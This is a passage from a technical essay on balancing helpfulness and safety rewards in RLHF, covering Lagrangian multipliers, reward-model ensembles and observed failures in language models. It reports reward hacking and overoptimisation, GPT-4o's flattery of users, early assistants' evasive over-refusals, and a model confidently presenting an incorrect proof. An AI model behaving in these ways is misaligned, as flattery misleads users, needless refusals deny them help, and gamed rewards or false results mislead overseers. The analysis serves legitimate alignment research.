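The proportional term is also sensitive to noise, because it passes every fluctuation in the measured cost straight to the penalty. In a fairness experiment, the controller was unstable until the team turned on the running average. Too much damping also causes problems. In the image experiment, increasing the proportional term reduced overshoot at first, but increasing it further kept training from reaching the limit at all. *CSPO* (2026) also criticizes PID control for adding settings to tune.

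Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, try to reduce that burden. Their controller keeps a running estimate of everything that disturbs the cost, including noise and changes in the policy, and adjusts the multiplier to cancel it. It also starts with the limit at the policy's current cost and tightens it smoothly to the real limit, which avoids a huge initial violation. The table shows the share of training during which the cost exceeded the limit for four underlying algorithms. In the simulated task, a car-like robot has to drive to goals while avoiding hazards.

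| Algorithm | Plain multiplier | PID | New controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| DDPG | 71% | 72% | 68% |
| TD3 | 75% | 73% | 71% |

The new controller helped a lot with PPO and TRPO but very little with the other two. In a separate test, removing the gradual tightening raised PPO's violation rate from 33% to 65%, so much of the benefit may come from that simple schedule. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of around 20 points for PPO. Even the best combination broke the limit for a third of training, which matters if the robot is learning in a real building.

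*SPPID* (2026) shows that PID-controlled multipliers follow the same kind of path as the augmented Lagrangian, an older optimisation method that adds a penalty on the squared constraint violation. Stooke and colleagues had already noted that such a penalty damps the swings in a similar way.

### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues brought the plain multiplier to language models in 2023. They wanted the most helpful model whose every response had a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every possible response, so they settled for a limit on the average:

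maximise E[ R(x, y) ] subject to E[ C(x, y) ] + d ≤ 0

R is the helpfulness score, C is the cost score, and d sets a safety margin. The margin was 0 in the first round of training and 3 in the next two.

The multiplier followed a moving average of the cost, and its update was

ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · (average cost + d)

Updating the logarithm of the multiplier λ keeps λ positive but makes it slow to react when it is small. With the later rounds' α of 0.04 and a cost 3 points over the limit, one update raises λ from 0.5 to 0.53, but from 2 to 2.54. If the model began producing unsafe outputs after a long safe period, the penalty would therefore recover slowly. The moving average filters noise but adds some further delay.

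Three rounds of training Alpaca-7B, a small open model of the time, cut the share of its responses that human raters flagged as harmful from 53.1% to 2.5%. Raters also found the final model more helpful. These improvements can't all be attributed to the multiplier, because each round also brought new preference data and retrained reward and cost models, and the last two rounds added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers.

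The comparison with fixed weights better isolates the multiplier's effect. The team trained with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 or more favoured harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results but improved the model less than the learned multiplier did, as judged by GPT-4. In theory, if the policy could reach the optimum for any weight, some fixed weight would match the constrained solution. The learned multiplier's advantage could mean that changing the weight during training helps the policy learn, or that the best fixed weight lay between the ones tried.

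Dai and colleagues say that the multiplier shrank once the model met the safety limit, which avoided pushing harmlessness too far. They mention no repeated swings.

### When safe answers pay for unsafe ones

A limit on average cost lets safe responses offset unsafe ones, a problem that a perfectly steady multiplier would not fix. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. If a model gives two responses with costs of −10 and +5, the average is −2.5 and the constraint holds, although the second response is unsafe. The multiplier then falls, and training puts more weight on helpfulness.

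Their remedy is to replace every negative cost with zero before averaging. The two costs become 0 and 5, the average is 2.5, and the very safe answer no longer makes up for the unsafe one. The method, RePO, trains on helpfulness alone for safe responses, and on helpfulness minus a weighted cost for unsafe ones. Its penalty weight grows with the average of the rectified costs:

λ ← min(λ_max, λ + α · E[ max(C, 0) ])

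This rule can never lower λ, so the cycle of overshoot and relaxation described by the spring equation can't occur. But the penalty also can't relax after an early unsafe phase. Because a language model gives some probability to almost any response, the average rectified cost is unlikely to reach exactly zero, so λ would probably rise to its cap in a long enough run. RePO then trains with a fixed penalty on unsafe responses.

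The evidence that compensation happens in practice is fairly direct. The Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B had an average cost of −12.5, far below the limit of zero, yet 9.4% of its responses had a positive cost. With RePO, 3.9% did. These scores came from the same cost model that RePO trained on, but GPT-4 also judged 72% of RePO's responses safe, compared with 51% for Safe RLHF. Peng and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 3B with both methods, and GPT-4 rated 69% of responses safe with RePO and 46% with Safe RLHF. On both models, the helpfulness score rose slightly under RePO and fell under Safe RLHF.

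The objection is strongest when costs have no fixed range. A cost of −10 has no obvious meaning beyond "safe", since the size of the score comes largely from comparisons between responses. If the cost were 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, a limit on the average cost would be a limit on the share of unsafe responses, and an exceptionally safe response would count the same as any other safe one.

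Other projects have stopped learning the weight during training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty on positive costs. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* finds the multiplier λ before the model generates anything for users. With a KL penalty and the best policy for each λ, the average cost never increases as λ rises, so a binary search on a small set of prompts finds the right value. This method avoids oscillation because the model's parameters never change. It still limits only the average cost, so low costs on some responses can compensate for high costs on others.

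### Evidence of swings in language models

Stooke and colleagues measured repeated swings in control tasks and showed that damping removes them. There is less evidence for language models, and the published accounts of how a multiplier moved mostly describe one rise and one fall. In *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), the multiplier rose while the model's cost exceeded the limit and fell once the cost was within it, but the run had only 20 steps, which may be too few for a slow swing to repeat. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) combines learned multipliers with GRPO and tests them on a set of school mathematics questions. It reports that its models met all the limits on the training problems, with a small shift on the test problems.

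Training on real robots can also settle quickly. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), a multiplier that balanced imitation against reward rose above 1 early in training, then fell and levelled off at about 0.3.

Some research on language models describes this oscillation. *RedRFT* (2025), a benchmark for training models to write adversarial prompts, warns that a badly chosen learning rate makes the multiplier oscillate severely and destabilizes training. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, show persistent oscillation in a toy version of the problem. The policy chooses between two responses and may give the more rewarding one a probability of at most 0.3. The reference model is already at that limit, so the best policy is to stay there. With step sizes of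 0.6, the standard method failed to settle, despite a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05.

The step size and the order of the updates probably matter a lot in that example. In a linear approximation near the solution, the swings grow by about 2% per step if the policy and the multiplier update simultaneously from old values. If the multiplier responds to the new policy instead, the swings shrink by about 1.5% per step. They also shrink with simultaneous updates if both step sizes are below about 0.24, because the damping from the KL penalty then outweighs the growth caused by the steps.

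Li and colleagues also trained Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. They deliberately chose large steps to make the standard method unstable. The policy's learning rate was about five times the one Dai and colleagues had used, and the multiplier's was at least twelve times as high. The standard method ended with worse safety scores. Their own version, which replaces the latest violation g_t in the multiplier's update with

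2g_t − g_{t−1} = g_t + (g_t − g_{t−1})

met the safety limit with competitive rewards. The extra term is the latest change in the violation, so this is the damping term from the small example under another name. The experiment shows that a language model can suffer from an undamped multiplier when the steps are too large. But what Li and colleagues report for that run is poorer safety at the end, rather than a policy that repeatedly went back and forth between helpfulness and caution.

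## What ensembles of reward models can and cannot settle

The methods described so far treat each reward's scores as correct. But a reward model only estimates its objective, and a policy trained against it for long enough tends to exploit its errors. Developers often respond by training several reward models for the same objective, called an ensemble, and combining their scores. The arithmetic is the same as for combining helpfulness and safety scores, but disagreement between the scores means something different. If three helpfulness models give a response 6, 5 and 1, at least two of them are wrong. A helpfulness model that gives it 6 and a safety model that gives it 1 may both be right, because a response can be both useful and dangerous.

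*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* uses "ensemble" to mean an equal mixture of a model's "helpful" and "honest" output heads. When a user asked how to scan files for credit card numbers, the helpful head wrote a usable script, but it contained a faulty installation command and printed the card numbers on the screen. The honest head avoided both problems. A faulty command isn't helpful either, so this disagreement exposed an error. When a user asked what Real Madrid's president thought about Ronaldo's contract, the helpful head speculated about the player's future, while the honest head kept to what the source passage said. This disagreement is closer to a real trade-off, because readers may like the speculation even though the passage doesn't support it.

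### Treating two objectives as an ensemble

The lowest score in an ensemble is a cautious estimate of one true value, and better data could show whether the estimate was good. Taking the lower of a helpfulness score and a safety score is a way to combine two objectives, called the minimum rule. Someone may prefer this rule, but no data about the response could show that it is correct.

Another common ensemble rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement, and it does more harm when the scores measure different things. For a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, the mean minus λ times the variance is

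(h + s)/2 − λ(h − s)²/4

Once s exceeds h by more than 1/λ, further gains in safety lower the reward. With λ = 0.5 and a helpfulness score of 2, the reward is 2 if the safety score is also 2, 2.5 if it is 4, and only 0.5 if it is 8. Training would therefore push the policy to make a very safe but unhelpful answer less safe. The same formula is reasonable for two models of helpfulness, because a score of 8 from one and 2 from the other suggests that something has gone wrong.

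### Three rules

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores R₁ to R_k of an ensemble:

- Mean: the average of the scores.
- Worst case: the lowest score.
- Uncertainty-weighted: the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores.

Suppose three models of the same objective score two responses, and λ = 0.5.

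| Response | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| B | 6, 5, 1 | 4 | 1 | 4.67 | 1.67 |

B ranks higher under the mean, and A ranks higher under the two cautious rules. Choosing A avoids a mistake if B's score of 1 reflects a real flaw, but it means rejecting the better response if that score is wrong.

These comparisons require the models' scores to share a zero point, which ordinary preference training doesn't set. If the third model's scores were all 10 points lower, its score would be the minimum every time and the other two models would have no effect. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by adding a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each preference pair, which keeps every model's scores centred near zero.

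### One formula behind the rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one expression. The argument runs as follows:

1. Replace the single score with a probability distribution p over possible scores. For response B, p gives 6, 5 and 1 a probability of one third each.
2. Imagine an adversary who replaces p with another distribution Q to make the average score as low as possible, but who pays a charge of β · KL(Q ‖ p) for the change.
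3. The adversary's best choice makes Q proportional to p · e^(−r/β), which moves probability towards the low scores.
4. The adversary's total at that choice is the effective reward, −β log E[e^(−r/β)].

The effective reward can be expanded as

μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …

where μ is the mean, σ² the variance and κ₃ the third central moment, which measures how lopsided the distribution is. As β grows, every term after the first vanishes and only the mean is left. As β shrinks towards zero, the adversary can put all the probability on the lowest score, which gives the worst-case rule. Stopping after the second term gives the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 1/(2β).

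| β | A, exact | A, two terms | B, exact | B, two terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.97 | 2.97 | 3.76 | 3.77 |
| 1 | 2.69 | 2.67 | 2.07 | 1.67 |
| 0.1 | 2.11 | −0.33 | 1.11 | −19.33 |

The exact reward favours B when β is above about 2.1 and A when β is below that. At β = 0.1, the two-term version gives B a reward of −19.33, although none of the three models scored it below 1. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the ensemble's scores could justify such a value. They still recommend the two-term version as a default, because a handful of models provides too little data to estimate the later terms. With five models, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%.

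The formula does not settle how cautious to be. Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same β as the policy's KL penalty, so that developers have one less setting to tune. In one experiment, Coste and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.01 and λ = 0.1, whereas matching β to that coefficient would give λ = 50. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two coefficients serve different purposes and need not match. The caution itself also depends on assuming an adversary. When Hahami and colleagues instead take a Bayesian average over the uncertainty, the variance term changes sign and uncertainty raises the reward.

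The rules don't carry over to separate objectives because the distribution p in the derivation describes uncertainty about one true score. A helpfulness score of 6 and a safety score of 1 do not mean that the response is worth either 6 or 1 with equal probability.

### What the early experiments found

Ensembles are meant to prevent a form of reward hacking called overoptimisation. As training continues, the reward model's score keeps rising, but the quality it was supposed to measure levels off and then falls. The two best-known tests of whether ensembles prevent this date from 2023 and used models that are tiny by current standards.

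Coste and colleagues replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters, so they could measure the "true" reward at any point. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, and they trained much smaller reward models on the labels. In one version, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds, which changed the initial output layer and the order of the data.

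The team first tested best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n responses and returns the one with the highest score. With n up to 12,500 and reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones, compared with a typical single reward model. With noisy labels, overoptimisation still occurred under the mean rule but not under the cautious rules.

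Reinforcement learning with PPO was a harder test. The cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when the team added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, which did not notably reduce performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final score. With noisy labels, variance among the ensemble's members grew about 2.5-fold during training under the mean rule, but only about 20% under the uncertainty-weighted rule. The policy trained on the mean had evidently moved towards responses that some members scored too highly.

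The noise in this experiment probably suited ensembles, because random flips don't favour any particular kind of response. Human raters often share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, and every reward model trained on their judgements can learn it.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and found more of these shared errors. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models at each size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, they gave the top score to different responses more than half the time.

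Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs had more varied errors and worked better. The table gives results for summaries of Reddit posts, with the largest reward models and the mean rule. It shows how often a still larger reward model preferred the selected summary to one from the starting model.

| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
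| Ensemble, different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Ensemble, different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

The choice of rule mattered less. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the worst-case rule was generally worse, though the cautious rules did slightly better with smaller reward models on this task.

None of the ensembles prevented certain patterns from spreading during reinforcement learning. About 8% of the responses in the helpfulness data were lists, but after training with an ensemble, roughly 50% of the model's responses were. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. In a task that rewarded factual consistency, summaries became short and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims to get wrong. All the ensemble members rewarded these changes. When every score is too high, the lowest one is too high as well, and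 the variance does not reveal the error.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what averaging removes. Suppose each of J models has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance

σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

and the expected disagreement among the models, measured by their variance on a response, is

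σ² · (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

provided that no model is consistently higher or lower than the others on a given prompt. Five models with uncorrelated errors reduce the error variance to 0.2σ² and show a disagreement of 0.8σ². Five models with a correlation of 0.9 have an error variance of 0.92σ² and a disagreement of only 0.08σ². The ensemble with far less disagreement is the less accurate one. At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of models leaves half the original variance. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four real reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones.

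An ensemble's scores alone cannot reveal an error that all its models share. If three models all give a bulleted list 5 points, the list may be worth 5, or it may be worth 3 and all three models may overrate lists by 2. Since the scores are the same in both cases, telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as a program that checks the answer or a fresh set of human judgements.

A theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) applies when a developer averages n reward models drawn independently from the same training process and finds the best policy for that average under a KL penalty. As n increases, the policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the average reward model the process would produce. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many models halve it. If the process is unbiased, the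 limit is the best policy for the true reward. But if the process overrates lists, adding models brings training closer to a policy that writes too many lists.

The rate can also be less reassuring than it sounds, because its constant can be as large as e^(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest possible size of a reward. With rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, that is about five billion. Real ensembles may do far better than this worst case, but the theorem does not guarantee that five models are enough when the KL penalty is weak.

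More complex rules for combining reward models have not helped much with shared errors. Afrin and Shihab compared five rules for combining five reward models, including the mean, the minimum and a variance penalty. They used each rule to choose among 32 attempts at each of 120 school mathematics problems. Every rule selected a correct answer for between 9% and 11% of the problems, and none was reliably better than the mean. The model that wrote the answers was right on only 3% of attempts, so the test could easily have missed a modest difference between the rules.

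### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

Five full reward models take a lot of memory. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to reduce this, gave one shared network three output heads and used the lowest of the three scores. In PPO, this did about as well as three separate models. But if sharing a pretraining run makes errors more alike, sharing almost the whole network is likely to make them even more alike.

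In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) need only one reward model. They train a small second network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. The network predicts poorly on unusual responses, so they subtract a multiple of its squared error from the reward. Unlike an ensemble's variance, this penalty can catch a response that every reward model would overrate, if the response is unusual. The table shows the accuracy of the chosen answer when a 3-billion-parameter model wrote 512 candidates per question.

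| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

The second network had trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Yet choosing the least unusual answer, without using the reward model at all, beat the reward model on all three tests and the combination on two. Much of the benefit therefore came from avoiding odd responses, which works well when the model's typical answer is decent but would work poorly for a policy that is supposed to learn something new.

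Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train one reward model to predict a range instead of a single score. In GRPO, they then shrink the advantages of responses with wide ranges. In their illustration, a wordy response with an unreliable score of 20 gets an advantage of +1.66, while a concise and useful one with a score of 8 falls below the group mean of 9 and gets −0.15. Their method would shrink the first advantage to almost nothing. On the half of the test examples where each method was most confident, their model explained 79% of the variation in UltraFeedback ratings, compared with 63% for an ordinary ensemble. These results are for predicting ratings on fixed datasets, and the paper leaves a broader test of policy training to future work.

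Weak evidence suggests that caution at one stage of training can make hacking worse at the next. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter model directly on preference pairs, each with a different strength of penalty for moving away from the reference model. They then trained each version against the average of three reward models and measured its accuracy on GSM8K. Their measure of cumulative hacking was 31 for the weakest penalty, 43 for the middle one and 146 for the strongest.

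Sahoo and colleagues argue that a strong penalty makes responses less varied, which leaves the policy fewer ways to improve without hacking the reward. Their measurements hardly support this. The three starting policies produced almost equally varied responses, and those of the most cautious policy became slightly more varied in later training. The hacking measure also excludes every period in which the reward rose less than accuracy, and those periods made up most of training. In any case, the experiment varied the distance from a reference model, so it does not show that a worst-case rule or a variance penalty backfires.

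### When the raters disagree

Even within a single objective, disagreement is not always error. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found that identically trained reward models score the same pairs of responses differently, and attributed this to limited data and randomness in training. But the people who supply the data can disagree because of ambiguous wording, personal interpretation or differences in values, according to research cited in *Hidden Consensus* (2026).

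An ordinary ensemble hides this second kind of disagreement, which is between raters. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one response and 40% prefer another. Every well-fitted reward model in the ensemble will score the first response higher by about log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, so the models will give nearly the same margin despite the split among raters.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) builds a set of reward functions to represent disagreement among annotators. For each pair of responses, the share of functions that score one higher should match the share of annotators who prefer it, and a separate policy is trained on each function. A variance penalty on this set would steer a policy away from any response that people disagree about, and the worst-case rule would score each response by the lowest reward that any function gives it.

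Pan and colleagues' predicted range may mix the two kinds of disagreement, because a response can get a wide range of ratings even when the reward model has learned that range perfectly. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures them separately, using the spread among several critics for the model's uncertainty and the spread among several human ratings for ambiguity in the objective. It still treats both as signs that the reward may be wrong. A developer who accepts that people legitimately differ could treat disagreement among critics as a reason for caution and disagreement among human raters as a reason to ask whose preferences the policy should follow.

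### One ensemble per objective

A developer with several helpfulness models and several safety models can keep model error separate from conflict between the objectives by combining the scores in two stages. First, a rule designed for error, such as the mean minus half the variance, turns the helpfulness scores into one estimate and the safety scores into another. Then a weighted sum, a product or a limit on harm combines the two estimates.

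| Response | Helpfulness models | Safety models | All four pooled | One ensemble per objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 7, 7 | 3, 3 | 3 | helpfulness 7, safety 3 |
| D | 7, 3 | 7, 3 | 3 | helpfulness 3, safety 3 |

Responses C and D have the same four scores, so every rule that pools the scores treats them alike. Separate ensembles for helpfulness and safety show that C is high in helpfulness and low in safety, while D's scores on both are uncertain. More preference data might resolve the uncertainty about D, but it would not resolve C, because the models in each ensemble already score C similarly and the developer still has to decide how much safety is worth.

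Ensembles can therefore remove a conflict caused by one reward model's mistake, but not a conflict between accurate rewards. In the earlier example of a user who asks how to kill a frozen program, one safety model might mark down the plain answer because of the word "kill". If four other safety models score it correctly, the mean largely restores the answer's safety score, and most of the apparent conflict with helpfulness disappears. The worst-case rule can prevent errors, but it can also create conflicts like this one, because one false alarm among the five is enough to make a harmless answer look unsafe.

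A variance penalty also shifts the balance between objectives. If the safety models disagree more than the helpfulness models, the penalty lowers the safety scores by more, and the policy loses more reward for answers whose safety is uncertain. A developer may want that, but should compare the combined scores with and without the penalty before setting the weights. With a cost model like the one in Safe RLHF, high scores mean harm, so the cautious estimate is the highest cost, or the mean plus a penalty. Code that takes the minimum of every ensemble, which is cautious for helpfulness, would use the lowest estimate of harm.

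Training a separate ensemble for each objective would take more compute than training one reward model on both, but *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* gives a reason to keep them separate. The paper identified neurons that promote one objective and often suppress the other, along with many neurons that serve both. The shared neurons had an outsized influence on the scores and encoded the two objectives in incompatible ways. An ensemble of models trained on both objectives could agree on a score that misjudges both, and the developer would have no separate estimates to help find the error.

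## Erratic and degenerate behaviour seen in language models

Methods of combining or correcting reward scores should be judged by how the trained model behaves. Behaviour is *erratic* if it changes without a relevant change in the situation, for example if a chatbot answers a question on Monday and refuses the same question on Tuesday. It is *degenerate* if it meets one objective by abandoning another, or meets both without doing anything useful. A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, and a model rewarded for short answers without false statements could satisfy both rewards by returning nothing. The agent that waited forever between two goals is an extreme case, since it scored highly with both critics but earned no reward, while a model that neglects correctness to gain a length reward is a milder case.

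A conflict between rewards could in principle make a finished model erratic. In the earlier example with a KL penalty, equal weights gave each of two one-sided responses a 42% probability, so a user who asked the same question twice would get opposite answers about a third of the time. Most of the best-known failures of real language models look different, and in several it is unclear whether two rewards conflicted.

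### Answer thrashing in Claude

The AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its safety report for the model, *System Card* (2026), describes a training problem about the area of a triangle. The model calculated 24 square centimetres but kept giving 48 as its answer. It wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident", corrected itself, wrote 48 again and at one point blamed a demon. Its final response derived 24 in one line and gave 48 as the answer in the next. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing" and had also seen it in the previous model, Opus 4.5.

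The correct answer is 24, but the label used to set the reward was wrong, so the model got a higher reward for answering 48. Suppose training used GRPO and one of eight attempts at the problem ended in 48. That attempt would get an advantage of +2.65, and the seven correct ones would get −0.38 each. After enough updates, the model tends to answer 48 whenever it meets this problem. Training on correctly labelled problems still reinforces sound arithmetic, and the two tendencies conflict only when the model works through this problem, gets 24 and has to write down an answer. A reward that depends only on the final answer wouldn't discourage the thrashing, because any response that ends in 48 gets the full reward regardless of the reasoning before it.

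Anthropic looked for signs of a memorised answer using an attribution graph, which traces a model's output back through the internal features that contributed to it. The graph traced the written "48" to a feature that promotes saying "48". This feature was already active during the problem statement, before the model had calculated anything. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's internal activity in words. When applied to a token in the problem statement, the oracle described a classic geometry problem with a standard answer of 48.

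Both results concern a single transcript, but they come from different methods and both support Anthropic's explanation that a memorised answer competed with correct reasoning. The conflict was therefore between an answer that training had reinforced and one that the model worked out on the spot. The reward was a mismeasurement, in the sense used earlier, and no second critic or reward is needed to explain the conflict.

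Anthropic also found that features related to panic and frustration were active during thrashing. Their activity is poor evidence of a conflict because the panic feature was also active in many long stretches of reasoning with no visible distress, and the frustration feature was also active when the model got stuck on a difficult integral. Anthropic estimates that the panic feature was active in about 0.5% of training episodes, but this is not an estimate of how often thrashing occurred.

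The April 2026 system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, contains a better figure. Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurred in about 0.01% of transcripts, about 70% less often than in the training of Opus 4.6, which implies a rate of roughly 0.03% for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview usually recovered and completed its task, but occasionally it gave up and returned an empty answer.

The same document revises the explanation because thrashing also occurred on variable names in code. Anthropic now thinks that memorised sequences in general can cause it, including ones unrelated to a wrong label. In an average over 40 examples, the model's internal representations of negative emotions rose when it first wrote the wrong word, stayed high while the thrashing continued and returned to normal once it recovered. This timing suggests that the apparent distress follows the error rather than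 causing it.

A long struggle in a transcript is not enough to show that a model is thrashing, let alone that it has a reward conflict. In one test, a tool that Mythos Preview needed for a simple question returned no output, and the model tried 847 times to work around the fault. In another, the model was asked to prove an unprovable inequality. It settled on the trivial case in which the free variables are zero, went over it 56 times and then confidently presented an incorrect proof. That response is degenerate because it has the form of a proof without the substance, but the impossible task is enough to explain it without a reward conflict.

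Anthropic saw no distressed thrashing in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6 and doesn't expect it to happen often outside training. That expectation is plausible if most of the memorised answers are to training problems, which users rarely enter.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI began releasing in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 had a more consistent fault. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI started a full rollback four days after the release began. The model generally leaned towards agreement, and OpenAI's account gives no sign that it switched back and forth between flattery and candour.

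OpenAI blamed this partly on the new reward based on users' clicks. Such a reward can outweigh the primary one even if nobody lowers the primary reward's weight. In a hypothetical example, a candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on the click reward, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. Training on the primary reward alone favours the candid reply. If the developer keeps the primary reward's weight at 1 and adds the click reward with a weight above 0.5, training favours the flattering reply.

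It is less certain that this is what happened. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI had seen memory make flattery worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. It calls its diagnosis an early assessment. It does not report a training run that removed only the click reward, or how often the clicks and the primary reward favoured different replies. Either would have helped to establish a conflict. Without them, the conflict is a reasonable inference from the timing and from users' known tendency to like agreeable answers.

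OpenAI's checks before release were poorly suited to catching the problem. A trial with a small number of users had good results, but such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward had trained the model to earn good ratings. The automated test results were also generally good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

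The update was at most partly degenerate. The model still answered questions and carried out tasks, but it became somewhat less honest and showed somewhat worse judgement in ways that won more approval. A weighted sum of rewards can produce this outcome even when it works as designed.

### Evasive answers in early assistants

Helpfulness and safety are the textbook example of conflicting objectives. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected separate sets of human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For the harmlessness set, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad answers. Reward models trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other, so Bai and colleagues trained on a mixture of the two.

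The policy could still lean too far towards harmlessness. Some versions recommended professional help for questions that were only remotely sensitive. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up by the same group, reported that the earlier assistant often refused to discuss controversial subjects. It could also get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. The group attributed this to crowdworkers rewarding evasive replies to harmful prompts.

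A reward model that does worse than chance on the other set must often prefer the reply that the other set's raters rejected, which is better evidence of conflict than OpenAI had for GPT-4o. But the prompts in the two sets also differed. A model trained mainly on ordinary requests learns to prefer fuller answers, and it sees few examples where a fuller answer is worse because somebody has asked for help with a crime. Some of the measured conflict may therefore have come from missing data, which would explain why a mixture helped.

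The evasive replies were mildly degenerate, since the assistant protected its harmlessness score by giving up on being useful. They could also look erratic, because the assistant might refuse an ordinary question that followed an offensive one, although it would have answered the same question in a new conversation. The refusal was predictable given the whole conversation, but the earlier offensive request was a poor reason for it.

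Developers have since changed what they reward. *Constitutional AI* replaced the human harmlessness labels with an AI model's judgements based on written principles, and aimed for an assistant that explains its objections instead of dodging the question. OpenAI's safe-completions training rewards refusals that offer something useful. Models still refuse too often, but Anthropic reports a lower rate of excessive refusal for Opus 4.6 than for its other recent models. Leaving out the helpfulness reward still easily reproduces the old failure, as Li and colleagues' harmlessness-only model showed.

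### Several goals in the prompt

Language models can also neglect an objective given only at run time. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave simple management tasks to two already trained models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model attempted each task ten times, with 100 steps per attempt. At every step, the prompt contained the current state, a separate score for each objective and the full history of the attempt.

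One task was to keep two quantities, A and B, near a target of 100. The model could add any whole number of units to either, and random changes pushed both up or down. The model earned 1 point for each unit it added. If a quantity was more than 10 units from its target, the model lost 10 points for each unit of distance from the target. The quantities did not affect each other, so a competent player could keep both close to their targets.

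Both models largely succeeded with one quantity. With two, they sometimes started well and then increased one far beyond its target. In one attempt, GPT-4o mini kept both under control for 41 steps, then kept adding to B and finished 227 units over. In another, over long stretches, it added five more units to B each time than the time before, until it was adding 325 at once. At the end, A was 3 units above its target and B was 10,978 above. Adding those 325 units earned 325 points, while the penalty for having too much of B was over 100,000.

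In a second task, the objectives competed for a budget of 10 units per step, which the model divided between two stores, A and B. Each store brought smaller gains as it filled up, and an uneven division carried a penalty. In one attempt, Claude 3.5 Haiku put every unit into A from step 11 onwards and finished with 1,076 units in A and 154 in B. By the task's formula, the last 10 units added about 0.9 points in A and would have added about 6.3 in B. The imbalance also incurred a penalty of 460 points on that step. An explicit hint about balance improved the models' performance, but GPT-4o mini still finished one attempt with 125 units in one store and 1,105 in the other.

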